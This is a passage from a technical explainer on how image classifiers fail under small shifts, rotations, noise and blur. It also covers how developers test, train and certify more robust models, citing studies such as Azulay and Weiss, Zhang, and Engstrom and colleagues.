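|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| VGG-16 | Keras | 5 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14 | 29 |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

In these tests, a single fixed shift changed up to 29 percent of the answers, though it was too small for a person to notice and nobody had searched for a harmful one. Interpolation can't explain the results on a black background, because the program moved the finished small picture by a whole pixel. Filling the background with colours blended from the picture's edge, instead of black, did not remove the problem. Enlarging the small picture from 100 to 101 pixels, without shifting it, also changed many labels.

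A small change inside the network can change the label when two classes are nearly tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top class moved. For the PyTorch ResNet-50 with images on a black background, it moved by 8.6 percentage points on average, too much to come only from near-ties.

Two further experiments point to subsampling as a cause. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer, a one-pixel shift changed under 5 percent of answers based on early layers, and the share rose with depth. They also trained a small CIFAR-10 network without subsampling. It was fully invariant to shifts, even for pictures at sizes it had never trained on, and its accuracy was about 80 percent, the same as a matching network with subsampling. Networks without subsampling need far more computation on large pictures, so designers rarely build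 them.

### How photographers frame their subjects

The networks had trained on random crops, so they had seen many pictures in slightly different positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that this taught the networks to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble the training set. ImageNet photographs have a strong framing bias. The researchers marked the eyes in pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can therefore fit the training set well without learning to recognise a small terrier near the edge of a picture.

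They tested this by changing the size of the picture on the black background. At about 220 pixels, close to the size the networks expected, a one-pixel change altered about 10 percent of the labels. At about 100 pixels, it altered about 30 percent for the more modern networks.

The effect of size could still be confused with that of the black border, so the researchers ran another test using only ordinary crops. They scored how typical each picture was by how closely a ResNet-50's internal description of it matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The chance that the label changed was close to zero for the most typical pictures and approached 30 percent for the least typical. This is a correlation, and unusual pictures may also be harder for other reasons, but it fits the size experiment. It also suggests that testing on neat, centred photographs will make a model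 look more stable than it is.

### What smoothing achieves

Zhang added the smoothing step to several standard networks and retrained them. He measured consistency, the share of pictures that get the same label after two different random shifts. The strongest of three filters raised ResNet-50's consistency on ImageNet by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. The filters also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though smoothing discards information.

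The effect was larger on CIFAR-10 when the network had not trained on shifted pictures. These are the results for a VGG network with the widest filter:

| Training | Smoothing | Consistency | Accuracy on shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shifts | No | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| No shifts | Yes | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| Random shifts | No | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| Random shifts | Yes | 98.8% | 93.2% |

Training on shifted images had already removed most of the inconsistency, and adding smoothing then slightly reduced accuracy. A network that labelled every picture "dog" would be perfectly consistent, so a tester needs the accuracy column as well as the consistency column.

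Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's smoothed ImageNet networks and found that shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed about 15 percent of labels. With ordinary crops of the least typical pictures, a one-pixel shift changed up to 20 percent. These results are compatible with Zhang's, because Zhang's ImageNet test used crops of ordinary photographs, on which the networks were already fairly stable, while the later test used the unusual pictures that account for most of the label changes.

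Another approach is for a layer to always keep the set of places whose values have the larger total. In the row of overlapping maxima, this would give 1, 1, 1, 1 before and after the shift. Chaman and Dokmanic (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, use adaptive sampling of this kind and report perfect shift invariance without smoothing. They tested it with circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. A real camera shift brings new scenery into the frame, so no network can guarantee an identical answer. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small, realistic transformations poorly.

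### Patches and position codes in transformers

A basic vision transformer subsamples only once, but in large steps. It cuts a 224-pixel picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers. If the picture moves by one pixel, every patch loses a sixteenth of its content and gains a new strip from its neighbour. If it moves by exactly 16 pixels, each patch's content moves intact to the next patch position, except at the border. Rotating the picture by 3 degrees moves its corners by about half a patch but leaves its centre in place, so the effect varies from patch to patch.

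The transformer then compares patches with each other in a step called attention, which takes no account of their order. Designers therefore add a position code. The simplest is a learned list of numbers for each of the 196 places, which the network adds to the patch's own numbers at the start. After a 16-pixel shift, the same content gets a different code. Relative codes instead depend on the distance or offset between two patches. One of these, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the score that measures how relevant patch j is to patch i:

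$$s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j-m\,\mathrm{dist}(i,j).$$

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers that the network computes from the two patches, and m sets how quickly relevance falls with distance. Shifting both patches by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged.

In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested how much information about position remains in a transformer's output. They used microscope images of uniform materials, where the content gives no clue to position, and trained a linear formula to predict each patch's coordinates from the transformer's output for that patch. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average position.

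| Model | Position code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained without labels | Rotary (relative) | 0.97 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | Learned | 0.86 |
| DINOv2, retrained with ALiBi | ALiBi (relative) | −0.06 |
| CLIP | Learned | 0.12 |
| ImageNet classifier | Learned | 0.07 |

Relative codes don't guarantee that position information disappears. Rotary codes turn the lists qᵢ and kⱼ by an angle that depends on position, so only the offset between patches affects their match, yet DINOv3, which uses them, had the highest score. Training seems to matter at least as much, because the classifier and CLIP kept little position information despite their learned codes. A high score is a reason for caution when building a classifier on DINO features, though a low one doesn't prove that a classifier gives the same answer after a shift.

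In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) compared a learned positional encoding with one that the network computes from the similarities between patches. They trained small four-layer transformers, identical except for the encoding, on upright pictures only. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent on rotated pictures.

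| Pictures | Angle | Learned code | Similarity-based code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows in four directions | 5° | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Arrows in four directions | 25° | 33.5 | 82.5 |
| Printed digits | 15° | 66.3 | 86.2 |
| Printed digits | 45° | 12.0 | 31.5 |
| Clothing | 15° | 58.2 | 64.6 |
| Clothing | 30° | 32.8 | 23.8 |
| Simple shapes | 15° | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| Simple shapes | 45° | 69.8 | 63.5 |

The choice of code alone can determine whether a network tolerates a moderate rotation, but the similarity-based code loses its lead at larger angles on two of the four datasets. Santomauro and colleagues prove that, for small angles, this code changes by at most a constant times the angle. They don't estimate the constant, so testers can't use the proof to set a safe limit. The published comparison starts at 5 or 15 degrees, so it doesn't show how much of each gap already existed on upright pictures.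 Large models trained on tilted photographs may behave differently.

### Noise, blur and resizing

Random noise, blur and resizing all damage fine detail more than large shapes. Zhang's smoothing turns one-pixel stripes plain grey, as the half-pixel shift did earlier. Stripes two pixels wide keep half their contrast, and stripes eight pixels wide only get softer edges. Shrinking a picture to half its width and enlarging it again has a similar effect, because the small copy can't hold patterns that repeat more often than every four original pixels.

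Noise hides fine detail without removing it. Suppose the texture of some fur varies by 0.1 from pixel to pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Single pixels are then a poor guide to the texture. But the noise changes the average over a 16 by 16 block of pixels by only about 0.2/16, or 0.0125, so the animal's outline is still clear. A person can recognize the animal from its outline, but a classifier that relies on the texture of the fur may fail.

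The network's layers can also turn noise that averages to zero into a consistent error. On average, such noise leaves the mean of four equal pixels unchanged but raises their maximum. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum rises by about 0.10, so max-pooling over blocks of four pixels would turn a uniform grey of 0.5 into about 0.6.

The standard test for such damage has been ImageNet-C, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It contains ImageNet pictures with several kinds of noise and blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital changes such as lower contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Its companion, ImageNet-P, contains short clips in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by rotation, scaling or tilt. Its score is the flip rate, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the classifier's top label changes.

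In Zhang's 2019 tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 60.6 percent of the ImageNet-C pictures on average, and its smoothed version misclassified 58.1 percent. Smoothing also lowered the flip rate on ImageNet-P from 7.9 to 6.9 percent. It helped most against noise and pixelation, which would fit with aliasing of fine detail being part of the cause. None of the works cited here includes scores for a 2026 classifier, so these figures can't serve as a baseline for one.

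Published ImageNet-C scores may be raw or normalised. The raw score is the average error, while the normalised score compares each error with AlexNet's, so that AlexNet scores 100. The same ordinary ResNet-50 has a raw score of 60.6 and a normalised score of 76.4. ImageNet-C does not test rotations or shifts.

### Recognising a turned object and noticing the turn

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. When an image is rotated, they can misname the object, which is the error a transformation attack is designed to find. They can also name the object correctly but be wrong about whether the image is rotated, which matters in robotics but not in image classification.

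Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed six models pairs of pictures. One task was to name the main object from a list of seven. In most of the pairs for this task, the second picture was the first one turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, angles that leave no empty corners. Another task was to say whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models. Guessing would score about 14 on the naming task and 50 on the rotation task.

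| Model | Naming, photographs | Rotation, photographs | Naming, sketches | Rotation, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 99.5 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 77.7 | 96.5 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 50.3 | 96.5 | 50.4 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50 percent on rotation because it answered "no" almost every time. It rejected all the mismatched photographs but accepted only 0.5 percent of the genuine rotations. A tester who saw only the score might think the model was guessing at random.

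The naming scores probably overstate how well the models recognise rotated objects, because the models saw the upright picture next to the rotated one and could name the object from the upright copy alone. The rotation question also has a shortcut, since a model can reject a mismatched pair by noticing that the contents differ. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, where familiarity with the objects helps less, GPT-5.2 scored 76 percent on the rotation question and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77 percent.

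Some of the errors also depend on how readily a model answers "yes". Qiu and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-30B a sheet with a character at four angles before asking about pairs of Malayalam letters. The share of genuine rotations it accepted rose from 2 to 87 percent, but the share of mismatched pairs it correctly rejected fell from 100 to 23 percent. Average accuracy rose only from 51 to 55 percent, while two worked examples raised it to about 76 percent. The sheet comes from RotBench, which avoids the shortcut of comparing two pictures by asking about one at a time.

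A model that can read a string both before and after it is turned upside down may still fail to predict what turning it will produce. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with strings that become different strings when turned upside down, as "16" becomes "91". Seven of the nine models read both versions correctly 89 to 99 percent of the time. When the models saw only the original and had to predict the turned string, none was right more than about 6 percent of the time. The reading scores don't show that the models can read upside-down text, because the turned string is itself ordinary, upright text. Models that accept plain text also struggled when given the string as typed characters instead of a picture, so the failure comes at least partly from reasoning rather than vision.

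To test recognition alone, the tester should show only the rotated picture and ask what it contains. The tester can then ask about the angle in a separate question. Both studies used models that are no longer the newest, so current models may score differently.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

The tester can trace a particular failure by changing one transformation parameter at a time and plotting the model's confidence in the correct class. Unlike a list of labels, the plot shows whether confidence declines slowly or changes suddenly.

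1. Start from the harmful combination that the search found, and set each parameter back to zero in turn. If removing the rotation restores the right answer but removing the shift doesn't, begin with the angle.
2. Vary that parameter alone in small steps. For shifts, place a 160-pixel copy of the picture in a 224-pixel frame and move it across in steps of one pixel, which takes 65 queries. Plot the strongest rival class too, so that near-ties are visible.
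3. Repeat the run with black, average-colour and mirrored borders. Then take crops from a larger photograph, which need no fill at all.
4. Blur every copy slightly, including the unshifted one, and repeat. The unshifted copy shows how much confidence the blur costs by itself.
5. Repeat with the object at several sizes, and then on at least a few dozen other pictures, because one picture may be unusual.
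6. For noise, average the confidence over several random draws at each strength, so that one unlucky draw doesn't look like a trend.

The shape of the curve suggests a cause, which a second test can check.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence swings from pixel to pixel but recovers at multiples of 32 | Subsampling in a convolutional network | Compare with a version retrained with smoothing |
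| Confidence recovers at multiples of 16 | A transformer's patch grid | Repeat with a model that uses another patch size |
| Confidence drifts and doesn't recover at those multiples | Position codes or the border | Change the fill and keep the shift |
| Errors appear with only one kind of fill | The border | Use crops from a larger photograph |
| Errors appear only at fractions of a pixel | Interpolation | Use whole-pixel shifts |
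| Small objects fail and large ones don't | Framing of the training pictures | Enlarge the object without changing its position |
| Confidence falls steadily with both blur and noise | Reliance on fine detail | Blur the background and the object separately |

The multiples depend on the network's total subsampling factor or patch size, so the tester should look that up first. Some DINOv2 models, for example, use 14-pixel patches. The tester should also shift the picture after the program has resized it. If the program shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width, a 32-pixel shift in the original becomes only 8 pixels in the model's input, and the resizing may introduce aliasing of its own.

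If blurring the input flattens the curve while confidence stays high, fine detail probably triggered the errors. If the swings remain, subsampling may still be the cause, because the network's thresholds can create new fine detail from a blurred picture.

Some pictures fail only when they are both rotated and shifted, so varying one parameter at a time can't measure worst-case accuracy, though it can explain a failure. If setting either the rotation or the shift back to zero restores the right answer, the tester can plot the classifier's confidence over a small grid of rotations and shifts. A 21-by-21 grid takes 441 queries and shows whether the harmful settings form one broad region or many isolated points.

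## Training, testing and certifying a more robust model

After a search has found transformations that fool a model, the developer can train the model on such transformations, take a vote among its predictions on several altered copies of each picture, or straighten the picture before classifying it. None of these repairs proves that the model is robust, so the developer needs to search again after each one. Certification can prove robustness, but it takes much more computing and usually covers a narrower range of transformations. The developer can combine any of these methods with safe downscaling or with smoothing before subsampling, both described earlier.

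### Random augmentation

The defense that adds the least computation applies one random transformation from the allowed range to each picture every time it is used in training. It needs no extra runs of the model, only the time to resample the picture. Engstrom and colleagues trained with the same range of rotations and shifts that they used in their attack. Accuracy under their 775-point grid search rose from 26 to 96 percent on MNIST and from 3 to 59 percent on CIFAR-10.

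On ImageNet it rose only from 31 to 33 percent, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 76 to 66 percent. Testing with one random transformation per picture would have hidden the problem, because augmentation raised accuracy on that test from 63 to 69 percent.

### Worst-of-k training

Worst-of-k training spends more computing to find harder examples. For each picture, the program draws k random transformations, runs the model on all of them, and adjusts the weights w using only the one with the highest loss:

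$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{i=1,\dots,k} L_w\big(T(x;t_i),\,y\big).$$

With k at 10, each picture needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long. Training on the worst of all 775 grid points would take hundreds of times as long as standard training.

Suppose 5 percent of the allowed changes to a picture fool the model. Each time the picture comes up in training, random augmentation has a 5 percent chance of using one of those changes. Worst-of-10 training, which tries 10 random changes and trains on the one with the highest loss, has about a 40 percent chance. With worst-of-10 training, Engstrom and colleagues reached 69 percent accuracy against a grid search on CIFAR-10 and 53 percent on ImageNet, and the ImageNet model lost no accuracy on unaltered pictures.

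### Voting over random copies

Voting classifies several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 percent, and returns the most common label. It does not change the model's weights, but with ten copies, classifying an image takes ten times as much computing.

How much voting over random copies of an image helps depends on how isolated the model's failures are. Suppose an attacker has found a harmful setting, but the model is right on 70 percent of the copies made with random settings around it. If the votes are independent and all the wrong ones agree on one label, a vote over eleven copies is right 92 percent of the time. If the model is right on only 40 percent of the copies, the vote is right 25 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single random copy.

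The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The angle is the largest rotation used in training.

| Training | Vote | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 80.4 | 7.9 | 73.2 | 40.2 |
| Random, 30° | No | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Random, 30° | Yes | 92.7 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 44.5 |
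| Worst-of-10, 30° | No | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10, 30° | Yes | 93.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-of-10, 40° | No | 91.0 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 50.2 |
| Worst-of-10, 40° | Yes | 93.4 | 81.5 | 73.4 | 56.2 |

Combining worst-of-10 training with voting gives the best results, 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result also depends on training with a wider range than the attack uses. The wider range probably helps because the attacker may already have rotated the picture by 30 degrees, and the voting step can rotate a copy by another 15.

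On CIFAR-10, random augmentation with a vote does about as well as worst-of-10 training without one. A developer can therefore do the extra computation during training or do a little with every classification. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training is clearly better.

Because the copies are random, the classifier can mislabel an attacked picture on one run and label it correctly on the next. An attacker who can resubmit a picture gets several chances, so a tester should run each picture more than once and report how often the classifier mislabels it.

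### Penalising changed answers

Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for any difference between the model's output on a picture and its output on a transformed copy. In one version, training minimises

$$L\big(T(x;t),y\big)+\lambda\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

Here p_c is the probability of class c on the transformed copy, q_c is its probability on the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

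Suppose the model is choosing between two classes and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the upright picture and 0.6 on the rotated one. Both answers are right, but the penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Training therefore pushes the two outputs closer together even when the rotation doesn't change the answer.

The table gives the average percentage correct over five training runs. In the second row, the loss is computed on the unaltered picture, and only the penalty uses the transformed copy. The last row is for a network that has quarter turns and mirroring built into its filters and was also trained with random rotations.

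| Training | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 94.0 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Random transformations with penalty | 96.2 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 96.1 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Built-in quarter turns | 95.1 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 71.6 |

With the penalty, training on a single random transformation per picture does slightly better under the grid than worst-of-10 training without it, and takes much less computing. So the penalty probably gives the most robustness for the computing it needs of all the repairs here. Yang and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the test pictures, which makes the figures a little too favourable, but they report that a wide range of values worked.

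They also prove that, with unlimited data and labels that stay the same under every transformation, a model can be made robust without losing accuracy on unaltered pictures. The SVHN results agree with the proof. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training lowered that accuracy by 1.4 points, so the theoretical result doesn't hold exactly for a finite training set.

Gradient search is a poor attack, but it was useful in training. Training with five gradient steps per picture and a version of the penalty gave 78.9 percent accuracy under the grid search, the highest CIFAR-10 figure in the main comparison. A search used in training only has to supply useful examples over many passes through the data. It doesn't have to find the worst case for each picture, as a test does.

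### Training on transformations found by search

Volpi and Murino search for harmful chains of colour and contrast changes while the model is still training:

1. Start with a list that contains only "no change".
2. Train for a while, applying a randomly chosen entry from the list to each picture.
3. Search for the chain that does the most damage to the current model on a sample of training pictures, and add it to the list.
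4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about 100 times, then finish training.

On CIFAR-10, each search tried 100 or 110 chains on 2,000 pictures and was followed by five passes through the training set. The search ran the model nearly as many times as the training that followed, but each run in training took more computation because it included a backward pass.

The table gives accuracy in percent under a new genetic search on the finished model.

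| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 57 | 31 |
| Random chains | 93 | 86 | 81 |
| Chains found by random search | 98 | 87 | 82 |
| Chains found by genetic search | 98 | 91 | 82 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on random chains, which requires no search. Genetic search adds five points on CIFAR-10 and about one on the street scenes. Its four-point lead over random search on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because the random-search result varied by about five points among only three networks. The CIFAR-10 models trained with genetic search also generalised somewhat better to STL, a separate set of photographs. They scored 53 percent, compared with 50 percent after training on random chains and 47 percent after ordinary training.

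According to *FuzzAug* (2024), which applies a related idea to software testing, SENSEI also uses a guided search. It chooses variants of the training data by genetic search, on the view that this finds better variants than random choice does. It can also save computing by skipping data that looks uninteresting in the search. Suppose a search makes training on a picture take six times as long, as worst-of-10 does, and the program can skip the search for 70 percent of the pictures. Training then takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6, or 2.5 times as long as usual, plus the time spent deciding what to skip. The model may handle a picture well early on but become easy to fool on it later, so the program has to recheck skipped pictures from time to time.

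A developer can also repair a finished model by collecting its failures and retraining on them. *FuzzInsight* (2026) does this with fuzzing, which repeatedly alters a set of starting pictures, called seeds, and keeps the results that are new to the network or make it fail. Retraining on the failures raised accuracy by up to 86.78 percentage points. That gain is possible only if the original accuracy was below 13.3 percent, so most of the test pictures must have been ones the original model got wrong. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the rise from 3 to 59 percent under a grid, which was measured using ordinary test pictures. On CIFAR-100, giving all seeds an equal share of the search raised accuracy by 84 points on average and also improved accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.4 points.

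The choice of seeds seems to matter more than the coverage measure. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, retrained a network that finds people in crowded photographs. They set aside 5,000 pictures, altered their colours, sharpness, position and scale, and added those on which detection became much worse to the training set. In a second version, they kept only failures that also activated more neurons. Retraining improved the standard detection score by a relative 26 to 64 percent, depending on the kind of robustness tested, but requiring failures to activate more neurons brought no benefit. This agrees with DeepEvolution, where coverage was a poor guide to the number of errors.

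### Straightening the picture first

A spatial transformer is a small network that estimates how a picture has been rotated, scaled, sheared or shifted and reverses the change before classification. Earlier versions were hard to train because they predicted all six parameters of the affine transformation together and could collapse the picture into a line. In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) predict each kind of change separately and limit its size. Their network reuses the early layers of the classifier, so it adds only about 2 percent more trainable weights.

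A frozen vision transformer classified 98.9 percent of upright digits correctly but only 53.0 percent of rotated ones. With the straightening network in front, it classified 96.1 percent of the rotated digits correctly and lost about 2 percent on upright ones. The correction also made some correct answers wrong. For the digit 2, the worst case, it fixed 4,510 of 4,991 errors but spoiled 372 of 4,297 correct answers.

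These figures are averages over rotated pictures, and worst-case accuracy could be much lower. If a test used ten angles per digit, an error rate of 3.9 percent could mean that 39 percent of the digits fail at one of their angles. The straightening network also gives attackers a new target, since they can look for a change that makes it turn the picture the wrong way. Its advantage was smaller on photographs of moths, where the comparison included ordinary augmentation. On turned, scaled and sheared photographs of European species, the plain classifier scored 90.2 percent, augmentation 95.1 percent and the best version of the straightening network 96.5 percent.

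### Robustness to one change and not another

Training makes a model more robust only on the kinds of picture it sees during training. Rotating and shifting a photograph produces a family of pictures described by three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. Darkening the photograph takes it outside that family, so training on rotations and shifts doesn't require the model to keep its answer. Similarly, the earlier grid tests showed that models trained on noise had almost no protection against rotations and shifts.

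A model trained to withstand rotations and shifts can lose some of that robustness when the image borders are filled differently. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on random rotations and shifts with black borders. It kept 60 percent accuracy under a grid search with black borders, but only 41 percent with mirrored ones. Training with a mix of fills largely fixes this, so a developer should vary whatever the attacker or the camera might vary.

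Training can also make a model more robust to a combination of changes but less robust to one of them. The ImageNet model trained on random rotations and shifts was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model when the grid search combined both. Under shifts alone, its accuracy was 46 percent, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary model. The reason isn't clear, since worst-of-10 training on the same range caused no such loss.

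Brightness also needs its own test. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report that random brightness changes of up to 40 percent cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 74 to 22 percent. Some robustness carries over from one family of changes to another. When Volpi and Murino trained digit classifiers on chains of colour changes found by genetic search, accuracy rose from 81 to 84 percent on a set of digits that differed from the training set only in shape. It rose from 37 to 49 percent on photographed house numbers, where colours and backgrounds also differ.

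### Searching the repaired model again

The transformations that fooled the old model are a poor test of the new one, because the search selected them for their effect on the old weights. After retraining, different settings may cause errors. If the developer trained on the old failures, the new model may only have memorized those images.

Finding errors usually takes a larger search after a model has been made more robust. If the share of allowed changes that fool the model on a given picture falls from 20 to 1 percent, the number of random tries needed for a 95 percent chance of finding an error rises from 14 to 299. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with random augmentation. It kept 80 percent accuracy under ten random tries but only 59 percent under a full grid search, so testing with ten tries alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by 21 points.

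The tester should use pictures that weren't used in the repair, and at least one search method that wasn't used in training. The model trained on the Affine Genetic Attack, for instance, has so far been exposed mainly to that attack. Running the new search on the old model as well separates the effect of the repair from the effect of a stronger search.

### What a certificate proves

Even if a search finds no error, a better search might. Certification proves that the model gives the correct label for every setting in the allowed range, including those between grid points. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which this proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under a search is an upper limit. If a program certifies 65 of 100 pictures and the best search finds errors on 30, the true robust accuracy is between 65 and 70 percent.

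A robustness certificate applies to the transformation as the software computes it, with a particular interpolation rule and border fill. Tilting a camera also brings new scenery into the edges of the image, which a certificate for rotating the file doesn't cover. Retraining the model voids the certificate, even if the weights change only slightly.

### Bounds on each pixel

One way to build a proof is to work out the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take over the range, and carry these limits through the network. For a neuron that adds up inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢ, where each input lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible sum is

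$$\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,l_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,u_i.$$

Swapping l and u gives the highest sum. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no setting in the range can change the model's answer.

These interval bounds are quick to compute but often too loose, because they treat the pixels as independent when a single angle determines all of their values. Suppose two pixels brighten identically from 0.2 to 0.6 as the angle goes from 0 to 1 degree, and a class score is the first pixel minus the second. The score is zero at every angle, but the interval bounds allow any score from −0.4 to 0.4.

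DeepG, an earlier verification method, keeps the connection by bounding each pixel between two sloped lines:

$$\underline{A}\,\theta+\underline{B}\;\le\;x'(\theta)\;\le\;\overline{A}\,\theta+\overline{B}.$$

In the example, both lines for each pixel are 0.2 + 0.4θ, so the difference is exactly zero. Interval bounds are the special case in which the lines are flat.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains how DeepG finds the lines. DeepG computes the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles and fits the line that lies below all of them with the smallest average gap. The pixel's value might still fall below the line between samples, so DeepG calculates a limit on how fast the gap can change. It then splits the range of angles into small pieces and checks the gap at the middle of each. If the smallest gap at the midpoints is 0.002, the gap changes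 by at most 0.1 per degree, and each piece is 0.1 degrees wide, the gap can't fall below 0.002 − 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.003 anywhere. Lowering the line by 0.003 therefore makes it valid for the whole range. DeepG finds the upper line in the same way.

DeepG solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel, which is slow. Cohen and colleagues' Super-DeepG replaces this step with a direct formula and the repeated splitting with a fixed division, so that a graphics card can process all the pixels together. On the first 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, of which the network classified 74 correctly, both methods certified 65 percent against rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per picture and Super-DeepG took 7.6. At those rates, 10,000 pictures would take DeepG 277 days and Super-DeepG 21 hours. Part of the gain comes from the hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics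 card.

The 65 percent isn't comparable with the 69 percent from worst-of-10 training, because it covers a much narrower range of rotations than the grid tests and no shifts. Larger pictures are harder to certify. With a network that had no special geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18 percent of TinyImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

A developer can also train a network to be easier to certify. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022, a different group from the one behind the invariance penalty) built a verifier fast enough to run during training, 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones. It uses simple intervals, which give loose bounds, and tightens them by cutting the range into tiny pieces. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, it needed pieces of 0.0002 degrees, or 100,000 for a 20-degree range. On a CIFAR-10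 network trained for this verifier, it certified 63 percent of pictures in about a second each. On the network from the DeepG comparison, it certified at most 23 percent, however small the pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65 percent. A low certified accuracy can therefore come from a loose proof as well as from a weak model.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses voting to provide a guarantee that can cover small changes to a picture. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the model is most likely to give when the picture is changed at random. If that label is far enough ahead of the others, a small extra change can't overturn the result, because it only slightly shifts the distribution of random copies.

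For a change whose settings simply add up, such as adding a constant to every pixel without clipping, a standard result gives the size of the guarantee. Let the random settings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, let the leading label have a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for any added change smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

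where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 10 grey levels, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the guarantee covers changes of up to 12.8 levels.

Rotation doesn't fit this rule because each turn interpolates the pixels, so turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives different pixels from turning it once by 30. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles across the range and compute an upper limit on how much a picture turned to any angle in between can differ from the nearest sampled version. They then use smoothing with pixel noise to show that the model tolerates a difference of that size around every sampled angle. On ImageNet, this certified 30.4 percent of pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Cohen and colleagues certified handwritten digits over the same range with DeepG, but report that the method doesn't scale even to TinyImageNet.

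The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to classify many random copies of each picture. The guarantee is also statistical, because the program estimates p_A and p_B from samples. Cohen and colleagues, who work on landing systems for aircraft, rule the method out for that reason. Proving the guarantee takes many more runs of the model. With 1,000 noisy copies at each of 1,000 angles, one picture would need a million runs. Li and colleagues reduce the number by sampling progressively.

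### Global optimisation

GeoRobust, the search by Wang and colleagues that divides the range of settings into boxes, can also support a proof that no setting in the range causes an error. For each box, it estimates the smallest lead that the correct class could have over the other classes. The proof holds if that lead is positive in every box and the lead never changes faster than the search assumes.

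This approach needs only the model's scores, so it works on large networks whose weights the tester can't see. It took about 1,300 queries per picture with four parameters. But the guarantee depends on the assumed rate, which comes from the steepest slope the search happened to observe. In the ResNet-50 test described earlier, the attack failed on 54 percent of pictures but only 31 percent passed the stricter test, which leaves 23 percent undecided. A tester with access to the weights could try a pixel-bound method on those pictures over a narrower range.
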